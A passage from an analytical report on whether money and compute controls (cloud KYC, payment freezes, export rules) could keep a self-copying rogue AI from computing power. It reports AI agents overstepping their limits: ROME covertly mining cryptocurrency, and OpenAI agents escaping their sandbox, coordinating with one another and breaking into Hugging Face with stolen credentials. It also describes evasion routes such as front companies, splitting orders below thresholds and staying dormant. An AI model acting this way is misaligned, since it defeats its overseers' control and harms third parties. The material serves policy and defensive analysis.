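| The AI doubles its money | 20 | 250 | 6 | 6 |
| Authorities freeze 30% of the original money | 7 | 250 | 6 | 6 |
| Authorities freeze 60% of the original money | 4 | 250 | 6 | 4 |
| Sellers close half of the accounts | 10 | 250 | 3 | 3 |

Freezing 30% of the money achieves nothing here, while closing three accounts halves the number of copies.

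The formula treats the inputs as separate, but money can buy some of the other inputs. In the first row, the AI has $700,000 left after paying for six servers. If it could pay people $25,000 a year for each extra account, a new copy would cost $200,000, and the AI could afford three more. Money would then be the limit again, so a freeze would reduce the number of copies it could run.

### What a copy costs

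Suppose an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour. A server with eight of them, which can hold a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, costs

$2.50 × 8 × 24 × 365 = $175,200 a year.

The uncompressed model needs two servers, which doubles the cost. A seller that tolerates abuse might also charge more. At the 54% premium that the bulletproof host MaxiDed charged for physical servers, one server would cost about $270,000.

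One copy of the weights can do the work of many agents, because a server can process many conversations at the same time. If 50 agents shared the server (an assumption that depends on the model and how fast each agent must work), each would cost

$175,200 ÷ 50 = $3,504 a year,

or 40 cents an hour. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, cite a Chinese developer's figure of about a dollar an hour for running one of its models, which is of the same order.

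These costs are falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that now needs a $175,200 server would cost about $13,500 in a year. But much of the drop comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. A rogue AI's weights don't shrink, so to benefit fully it would have to replace itself with a newer model or hand most of its work to one.

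### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues use the name "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that can pay for its own operation and extend it without human involvement. They assume that a developer sets its goals and may later lose interest or disappear, so such an agent isn't necessarily rogue, but it would face the same bills. It can support itself when

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts,

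with everything measured over the same period, such as a month.

For an agent that runs its own model on a rented server, the first and third costs largely overlap. Suppose the server costs $14,600 a month, tools $400 and transaction fees $200, and failures add a tenth to the total. The agent then has to earn

($14,600 + $400 + $200) × 1.1 = $16,720 a month.

That is a good professional's salary if one agent has the server to itself. If 50 agents share it, each has to earn only $334 a month, or about $11 a day.

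An agent that meets this condition still runs on a particular company's server or through an account tied to somebody's identity. Qu and colleagues point out that shutting off either one can disable the agent, however much money it has. To survive this, it would have to set up new copies faster than others shut them down.

### What AI agents have earned lawfully

Most of the evidence Qu and colleagues collected on earnings is from 2025. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. One of the leading agents at the time completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a lot since then, especially at software, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

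Even so low a success rate doesn't rule out a profit. If a project pays $200, an agent that succeeds once in 40 attempts earns an average of

$200 × 0.025 = $5 per attempt,

and makes money if an attempt costs less than that. The greater difficulty is finding customers, because few people would keep hiring a freelancer who failed 39 times out of 40. Qu and colleagues also note that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and operating costs together, so even a high score would not show that an agent could pay its way.

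Reports from outside the laboratory are mixed. One user claimed on social media that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a single week. Running the agent all week at a dollar an hour would have cost $168, so it would have roughly broken even. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost. A later attempt with newer models did better.

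The best-known earner is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The BBC described it as a cryptocurrency millionaire. Qu and colleagues caution that most agents of this kind depend on one source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, and that a change in a platform's rules could end it. Truth Terminal also owed its fortune to publicity, which an AI in hiding would want to avoid.

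Better models won't necessarily make lawful work more profitable for a rogue AI. Lawful companies can sell the same kind of work, with cheaper computing and no need to hide. Qu and colleagues expect large numbers of agents to push down pay for standardised digital tasks. That would also lower what a rogue AI could charge. If the price of a task fell as fast as the cost of doing it, cheaper computing would leave the AI no better off. It would do best in work that few other agents had learned to do, or where it could break rules that its competitors followed.

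### Can an AI hold money?

An AI has no passport or legal standing, so it cannot open a bank account unless a person or company acts for it. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that an AI can hold cryptocurrency without either, because anyone who can generate a pair of cryptographic keys can have a wallet. Xu presents this as the foundation for an economy in which agents trade with people as equals. A rogue AI could therefore own money even if banks refused to serve it.

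Spending the money is harder. Allen and colleagues observe that cryptocurrency still has little importance in ordinary payments. But the few sellers that matter to an AI are those with computing power, and Qu and colleagues report that a growing number of cloud services and sellers of access to AI models accept cryptocurrency. An agent that buys access to somebody else's model doesn't need its own weights or chips, but the seller can monitor its requests and cut it off.

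How copies share their money also affects how easily someone else can take it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself:

| Arrangement | How it works | What a freeze or withdrawal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each copy keeps what it earns | Stops one copy at a time |
| Shared wallet | All copies pay into and draw on one wallet | Can stop them all |
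| Two wallets | Each copy pays part of its surplus to the developer | Takes the surplus but leaves working funds |

They expect developers who want a profit to prefer the second and third. An AI trying to survive would have more reason to choose the first, though a copy that had a bad month could then run out of money while others had plenty. A freeze would also work only if the money were in a form that somebody can block.

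### What crime could pay for

Crime could bring in far more than blog posts. In November 2024 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of rogue AIs that copy themselves. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barriers to these AIs multiplying on a large scale, perhaps to the equivalent of millions of human workers. It suggested they could earn money by impersonating business contacts in e-mail scams, and could get computing power without being a legitimate company.

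Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion to such e-mail scams in 2024. One per cent of that would pay for

$28 million ÷ $175,200 = 160 servers

for a year. The Bybit theft would pay for about 8,600, before laundering costs. But Bybit was an exceptional success by experienced hackers with a state behind them. MaxiDed is probably closer to a typical criminal business. Its average yearly revenue would have rented fewer than three such servers, even if it had had no other expenses.

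Crime also creates victims, who complain to banks and the police. An AI that funds itself through fraud therefore raises its risk of discovery. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent built for a lawful purpose could still drift into crime if it adjusts its methods to maximize revenue. They think training an agent to respect laws and ethics would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

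All these calculations assume that a rogue AI has to pay for its computing. In two incidents, AI agents used computers without permission.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that built the agent ROME, describes the first. The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

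The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the violations continued, it compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes when the agent, ROME, was using tools and running code. ROME had used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection from a cloud server to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

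The incident is evidence that an agent can divert computing power without buying it, since the company was already paying for the chips. It doesn't show that ROME was trying to fund its own survival. The report gives no sums, doesn't say whether any coins reached a wallet, and describes the behaviour as a side effect of training.

Mining would also be an odd way for an AI to support itself. The Nebraska man who cheated two cloud companies earned only about 29 cents in cryptocurrency for each dollar's worth of computing. An AI that had access to chips and wanted more copies of itself would do better to run them on those chips. Mining makes sense mainly if the AI needs money for something else or expects to lose the chips soon.

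### OpenAI's agents on other companies' servers

The second incident was much larger. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on those 198 looked for ways to cheat.

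The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. By 8 July they had worked out how to leave messages for one another and get online. They found other people's login credentials exposed on the public internet, used them to get into Hugging Face, and ran code on dozens of its servers. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after 11 days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company did not know about the intrusion while it was happening.

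Agents had first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this within days, but the people who later handled the security response did not understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. One group of agents can therefore leave access for another, much as Garantex's managers prepared a successor before the police arrived.

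The agents did not pay for the chips or accounts they used. OpenAI was already paying for the chips, and the accounts belonged to other people. Customer checks would not have helped, because there was no buyer to check. For 11 days, the agents had chips, accounts and time, which are three of the things a rogue AI would need.

The incident is weaker evidence about an AI that tries to operate independently. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any attempt to get money or copy out weights. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, which is much easier than running a large model there. The agents would have stopped if OpenAI had shut down the computers they were running on. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses for its public products. In later tests, adding the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT made the model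 more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the other weeks depends mainly on OpenAI.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got online again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training, but found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this agent, too, was an unreleased research model. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused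 work with its most capable models, and in October it said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

Detection time had fallen from 11 days to 15 minutes, but stopping the model took ten times as long as detecting it. The time a rogue system has to act inside a developer therefore depends on how long the developer takes to shut it down as well as to detect it.

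### Rogue AIs that would never need money

An AI could stay inside the company that made it. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to detect or remove. METR expected this to change as models improved.

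80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to pursue their tasks aggressively, or at least to convince people that they have succeeded. More computing power helps with almost any task, so a model with no wish for freedom might still take some to get its task done. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for the same reason.

Inside a developer, the weights and chips are already in place, and the limit is how much computing can go missing before somebody notices. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and overlooks unexplained use below 0.1% (invented figures). An AI could take

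100,000 × 0.001 = 100 chips,

enough for 12 servers, or 600 agents at 50 per server. Renting those servers would cost $2.1 million a year, but the AI would pay nothing. A developer that accounted for its chips ten times more precisely would leave it enough for only one server. No bank would have any part in this.

A state could also provide the computing power. A government might run a model stolen from a foreign company or knowingly protect an AI that had escaped. The supply of chips would limit this more than money would. North Korea, for instance, could pay for controlled chips but would have to smuggle them in. A government that could use 1% of the computing power available in China would have about 28,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3,500 servers. But the AI could run only as long as the government wanted it to.

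Willing individuals could do the same on a smaller scale, out of sympathy, curiosity or hope of profit. If 100 supporters each gave $150 a month, they would raise $15,000, slightly more than one server's monthly rent. Each could also run a small model on a gaming card at home, paying only the electricity company. Like Europe's self-financed terrorist cells, such supporters would be hard to find through payments. They could run many weak copies at home but would have to rent a server for a strong one.

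### How the limit changes with size

Money is most likely to be the limit for a large, independent AI that has to rent servers. Each server adds to its costs, and money can also buy accounts, human help and the cooperation of less careful sellers, so losing money would weaken it in several ways at once.

| Servers | H100 chips | Rent per year | A comparable sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $175,200 | 50 agents earning about $10 a day each |
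| 100 | 800 | $17.5 million | The upper estimate of al-Shabaab's sugar tax |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $1.75 billion | Slightly more than the Bybit theft |

Money is a weak barrier for an AI that needs only a single server. Renting by the hour takes $20 to start, and $480 pays for the first day. Like a cheap terrorist plot, such an AI would survive losing most of its funds as long as it could find a few hundred dollars. It would more likely fail because it couldn't open an account or because the rental company noticed what it was doing.

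To run 100 servers, the AI would need a steady income of $48,000 a day. Lawful work might not bring in that much, and fraud could do so only with many victims. Money could well be the limit at this scale. But the AI would probably also need many accounts, and each one would give someone another chance to find it.

An AI that wanted 10,000 servers would probably find the chips, and the secrecy needed to keep them, harder to get than the money. It would need 80,000 chips, or 0.4% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the world total. Few companies could supply a meaningful part of that, and they would almost certainly notice such a large customer. Theft on the scale of the Bybit hack is rare but possible, whereas nobody is known to have secretly rented that many AI chips.

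Falling costs will make money even less of a limit. If the same work needed only a thirteenth of the computing, the 100-server operation would fit on eight servers and cost $1.4 million a year. It would also need fewer accounts and be easier to hide. Controls that work by making computing unaffordable would have to become stricter every year to keep an AI of a given ability from running.

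## Could customer checks and payment controls keep a rogue AI from computing power?

A rogue AI that needed more than a few servers might run short of usable accounts or chips before it ran short of money, so the companies that rent out chips are an obvious place to stop it. Most proposals for doing so would make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. These proposals were mostly designed for other targets, such as foreign hackers and developers of dangerous models, so they only partly fit the case of a rogue AI.

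### Checks on the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States require companies that rent out computing power to check their very large customers. They suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so in 2023 the checks would have covered only a handful of models, though many more exceed that threshold today.

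A cloud company could measure this from the chip-hours on the customer's bill, without looking at any code or data. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what outsiders think GPT-4 took, and an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A customer reaches the threshold after

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 13.9 million chip-hours,

or about 6,400 chips running for 90 days.

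Before that point, the company would have to identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, check their details against government registers, and ask what the computing was for. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The company would also report high-risk customers to the government, including those who were on sanctions lists, came from countries on the FATF's black list, had no clear source of funds, or wanted far more computing than leading models normally need.

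Egan and Heim mention rogue AI only in a footnote. They imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want cloud companies to make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

The proposal also draws on what went wrong in banking. American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by splitting their cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to split large projects between cloud companies in the same way. They want the companies to share customer information to catch this, although American competition law may restrict it.

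### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for cloud companies. They would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The scheme would cover American customers as well as foreign ones, and developers that run their own data centres. A cloud company might, for example, disable an AI that spreads like a computer worm.

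Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably let a cloud company tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one. The company couldn't learn finer details, such as what data the customer trained on, without looking at the customer's code and data. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential" computing, which makes this technically impossible.

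Knowing that a customer is running a model would not help much against a rogue AI, because thousands of ordinary businesses run them too. From the outside, the rogue AI's server would look like that of any small company with a chatbot.

### The American cloud rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have reached much smaller customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones, and that foreign resellers may not keep track of who their customers are. The rule would therefore have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever the size of the order, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did too. The companies would also have had to report any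 foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The department could also have restricted accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a country that many attackers used. The US Treasury threatened Banco Delta Asia with a similar power.

The rule had a large gap as a defence against rogue AI, because it covered only foreign customers. An AI acting through an American company, or through an American it had hired, would not have had to pass the checks. Cloud companies could also have applied for an exemption if they had good security practices to prevent abuse.

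Critics doubted that it would work even against hackers. Some commenters on an earlier version thought attackers were savvy enough to avoid identity checks, while others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign companies. ITIF, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce* (2024) that flaws in the government's approach would make it ineffective.

The rule seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on training runs, but the identity checks are based on an older order, which he issued on the last full day of his first term.

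### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has since acted on a narrower problem, remote access to restricted chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could therefore use them in a data centre in another country. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that changed this position and took effect on the 19th.

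Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

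12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split an order within a single company. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

This threshold is far lower than Egan and Heim's, and operators will have to learn more about their large customers to stay within it. But the duty depends on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, so a rogue AI renting through a front company in Ohio or Portugal would not trigger it.

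### Could AI agents carry identification?

Sellers could ask AI agents to identify themselves when they pay, instead of checking the person behind an account. Qu and colleagues mention two new payment systems for agents. Google's AP2 can attach a user's signed authorisation to a purchase, which shows the seller that somebody approved it and could help the seller trace a misbehaving agent to its owner. With x402, a website quotes a price and the agent pays immediately, typically in a stablecoin, without opening an account. This makes it easier to sell to an agent without knowing whether it has an owner.

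A rogue AI would have no reason to join an identity scheme. It could pose as a human customer or use credentials stolen from a lawful agent. The scheme would keep it out only if sellers refused every agent without identification and could tell agents from people. Qu and colleagues suggest tests such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. AI can already get past some of these tests and some banks' identity checks, so they can't be the only barrier.

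Qu and colleagues also propose that an agent's own money be available to pay for the harm it does. The law could give an agent a limited legal status, a little like a company's, so that a court could fine it or order it to carry insurance. Courts could also freeze or seize its funds. People who deployed the agent or profited from it would remain liable, so that they couldn't use its legal status to avoid responsibility.

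A freeze works only on money that somebody can block, and only after someone has linked a wallet to the AI. The AI's payments might look like those of any small customer. Payments could be easier to control where sellers receive them. Small cloud companies that accept cryptocurrency can use an outside payment company, which could refuse money from listed addresses. If a few such companies handle most of these payments, they might be a good chokepoint, as three banks were for the spam trade. No published study seems to show how concentrated cryptocurrency payments for servers are.

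### Training needs a cluster, but running a model doesn't

A rogue AI might want computing power to train a better successor or to run more copies of itself. Customer checks with a high threshold are much better suited to preventing the first.

| | Training a leading model | Running one copy of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | Thousands to tens of thousands | 8–16 |
| Connection between servers | Very fast | None or ordinary |
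| Usual way to order | Negotiation with a sales team | Online, by the hour |
| Time to reach 13.9 million chip-hours | 90 days with 6,400 chips | 198 years with eight chips |

Egan and Heim note that customers usually have to book large clusters in advance, and that cloud companies already check that these customers can pay. A customer could in principle split a training run between sellers, but training works best when all the chips can exchange data quickly. A rogue AI would therefore find it very hard to train a leading model from scratch without somebody noticing.

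In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to make large unauthorised training runs impossible by combining customer checks with a worldwide register of chips, licences, and limits built into the chips. They concede that parts of this are not ready for use. They also point out that better training methods keep reducing the computing a given model needs, so regulators would have to revise any threshold regularly. Assuming the need fell by two-thirds each year, a run that first took 6,400 chips would take about 240 three years later.

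Blocking training would leave a rogue AI with the abilities it already had. It could also make small changes to its own weights with far less computing power than full training requires, or switch to a newer open model that someone else had trained.

The threshold hardly affects running a model at all. Even 100 servers at one cloud company would take two years to reach it. Spread over ten companies, they would take 20 years, and even Egan and Heim's first warning, at half the threshold, would come only after ten. To catch a single eight-chip server within a month, the threshold would have to be

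13.9 million ÷ (8 × 24 × 30) = about 2,400 times lower.

That would also cover every start-up and university group that rents a server for a month. Egan and Heim deliberately leave the running of models out of their proposal, but they suggest combining it with the government's broader plan, so that all cloud customers get a light check and the largest get a thorough one. The light check would matter more than the thorough one against a rogue AI.

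Models much larger than DeepSeek-R1 would need more servers, but still not a special cluster. In a rough estimate from an online discussion among AI safety researchers, a model that takes up 10 terabytes runs on about 20 eight-chip servers. The servers have to pass on some 32 kilobytes for each token, so an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second could carry

1,000,000 ÷ 32 = 31,000 tokens per second.

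The estimate is hasty, but it leaves a lot of room for error. An order for 20 servers is easier to notice than an order for one, but it is still far below any threshold for training.

### Can copies start faster than people shut them down?

Since some orders will get through any check, the outcome depends on how quickly copies start and how long they last. Qu and colleagues express this as a race. A group of copies persists if

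rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns.

Suppose there are ten copies, and each starts one new copy every 20 days. If a copy survives for 10 days on average, it starts only half a copy in its lifetime, and the group shrinks. If it survives for 40 days, it starts two, and the group grows. With an average survival of S days and steady rates, the expected number after t days is

10 × e^((1/20 − 1/S) × t).

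| Day | Survival of 10 days | Survival of 20 days | Survival of 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 10 | 21 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 10 | 45 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 10 | 95 |

These are averages over many possible outcomes, so 0.1 means the group has very probably died out. The growth in the last column couldn't continue for long. After a year the formula gives about 92,000 copies, which would need over 700,000 chips if each copy had its own server. The AI would run out of money, accounts or chips well before then.

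Customer checks and quick shutdowns can make up for each other's weaknesses, so neither has to stop every order or find every server. If checks made accounts so hard to get that each copy of the AI started another copy only every 50 days, copies that survived for 40 days would start an average of only 0.8 new copies each, too few to replace themselves.

Sellers would probably have to act much faster than they used to, though. Hosting companies closed no more than 23% of the servers in any of MaxiDed's risk groups before the lease ran out, and the median lease for the riskiest servers was 31 days. If closures came at a steady rate, that implies an average survival of at least

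31 ÷ −ln(1 − 0.23) = 119 days.

A copy that lasted that long and started another every 20 days would produce about six. Those records end in 2018 and cover cheap servers, and sellers have more reason to monitor an expensive AI server. But many of MaxiDed's customers committed crimes that drew complaints, while a rogue AI doing quiet, lawful work might draw none.

It also helps to act while there are few copies. In the version with 40-day survival, a single copy still has a 50% chance that it and all its descendants will eventually disappear, through luck alone. For ten independent copies, the chance is only

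0.5¹⁰ = 0.1%.

Copies of a rogue AI may share a wallet, a seller or a recognisable pattern of orders, so investigators who find one could find many others.

The formula counts only running copies, not stored ones. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) points out that an AI could lie dormant on ordinary computers and would have to survive in only one place to spread again. Shutting down all its servers would therefore stop its activity but might not end the threat.

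### How many chips are already out of reach?

Segerie fears that humans might be unable to remove an AI that could pay for its own copies and adapt to avoid detection, and wants an international treaty to prevent the spread of such systems. Others in AI safety forums have debated how hard it would be to cut such an AI off.

One side argues that a rogue AI's crimes might be hard to stop, but its payments for computing would be relatively easy to stop. The more work the AI did, the more visible it would become. It would also have to keep pace with the leading developers while constantly hiding and using far fewer chips, or it would soon be too weak to matter.

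The other side replies that too many chips are already untracked. Gaming cards and data-centre chips are spread across the world, and many sellers ask almost nothing about the buyer. One participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without an identity check. An AI could also obtain chips through people or front companies. If it operated as dozens or hundreds of separate groups, the police might find it as hard to eliminate as an insurgency or a network of hackers.

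The two sides agree more than they seem to. The participant who argued most fully that rogue AIs would be hard to shut down did not expect them to get even 5% of the world's chips. This participant thought governments could keep rogue AIs from most of the supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen as manufacturers became more careful about who received new chips. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone could remove the last copies of a rogue AI, and how much it would matter if some survived.

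On present evidence, the pessimists are right that these controls wouldn't stop a small operation. Someone can rent a server without giving a name, and the main American proposal to change that has not become law. Nobody is known to have secretly rented tens of thousands of chips, so the optimists have the better case on large operations. But a small group of rogue AIs might still matter if governments wanted to slow down AI development, because companies have employees and offices that inspectors can visit and would be easier to restrain than AIs in hiding. Some participants in the debate worried about this.

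Qu and colleagues similarly write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They want governments to watch for unusual patterns of automated server orders and to make fully automated purchases slower or more expensive. Both measures would slow the rate at which a rogue AI makes new copies of itself.

### Is computing power easier to control than money?

Far fewer companies supply large-scale computing than supply banking. Egan and Heim name five American companies that offer or use the most advanced computing, and cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run. A regulator could supervise that many sites, whereas the FATF's standards have to work through many thousands of banks, lawyers and estate agents. Small orders lack this advantage because many more suppliers can fill them. MaxiDed alone used 394 hosting companies,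 and a private owner of a few gaming cards can also be a supplier.

Chips are also bulky and use a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 100 such servers need about a megawatt, which an electricity company would notice at an address that was supposed to be an office. Storing bitcoin leaves no such trace, since a private key fits on a piece of paper. But bulk is much less of a problem for an AI that rents servers than for one that owns them, because a renter can copy its weights to another machine in a few hours and leave the first behind.

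Banks and cloud companies both lose revenue when they turn a customer away. A cloud company has its own reason to check whether a customer can pay, but that check would not stop an AI that pays on time. Banks started to report properly only when they faced penalties, and an American cloud company currently faces no penalty for simply failing to ask who its customer is. Large penalties could backfire, as they did in banking, by leading companies to file reports mostly to protect themselves.

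One lax country can undermine either kind of control. An AI can rent a server abroad as easily as at home, and no equivalent of the FATF inspects how countries supervise their cloud companies. Egan and Heim propose creating one. They add that the United States could ultimately threaten to withhold chips from countries that didn't cooperate, much as it threatens foreign banks with the loss of their dollar accounts. The threat would be strongest against countries that want new chips every year, but it would do little about chips they already have. Heim and colleagues also warn that strict rules in only some countries could drive AI work to the others.

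Computing power is faster to cut off than money. A cloud company can switch off a server in seconds, while only 4% of the money stolen from Bybit had been frozen after two months. Computing power also can't be saved for later, so an AI that loses its server can't run until it has another. Discovering that there is something to switch off takes longer. OpenAI needed 11 days to notice agents on its own computers, and an outside seller would know much less about what its customer was doing.

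Checks on computing should also do less harm to lawful users than checks on money, as long as they apply only to customers who rent powerful AI chips. Almost everyone needs a bank account, and de-risking has cut off migrants, charities and whole countries. Few people need an eight-chip server, and most of those who do could show a passport or company papers. The 2024 proposal went much further. The legal analysis *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers* points out that it would also have covered services that deliver web pages, relay traffic and look up internet addresses. Dissidents and journalists sometimes need to use these anonymously, and checking their identities would do almost nothing to keep chips from a rogue AI.
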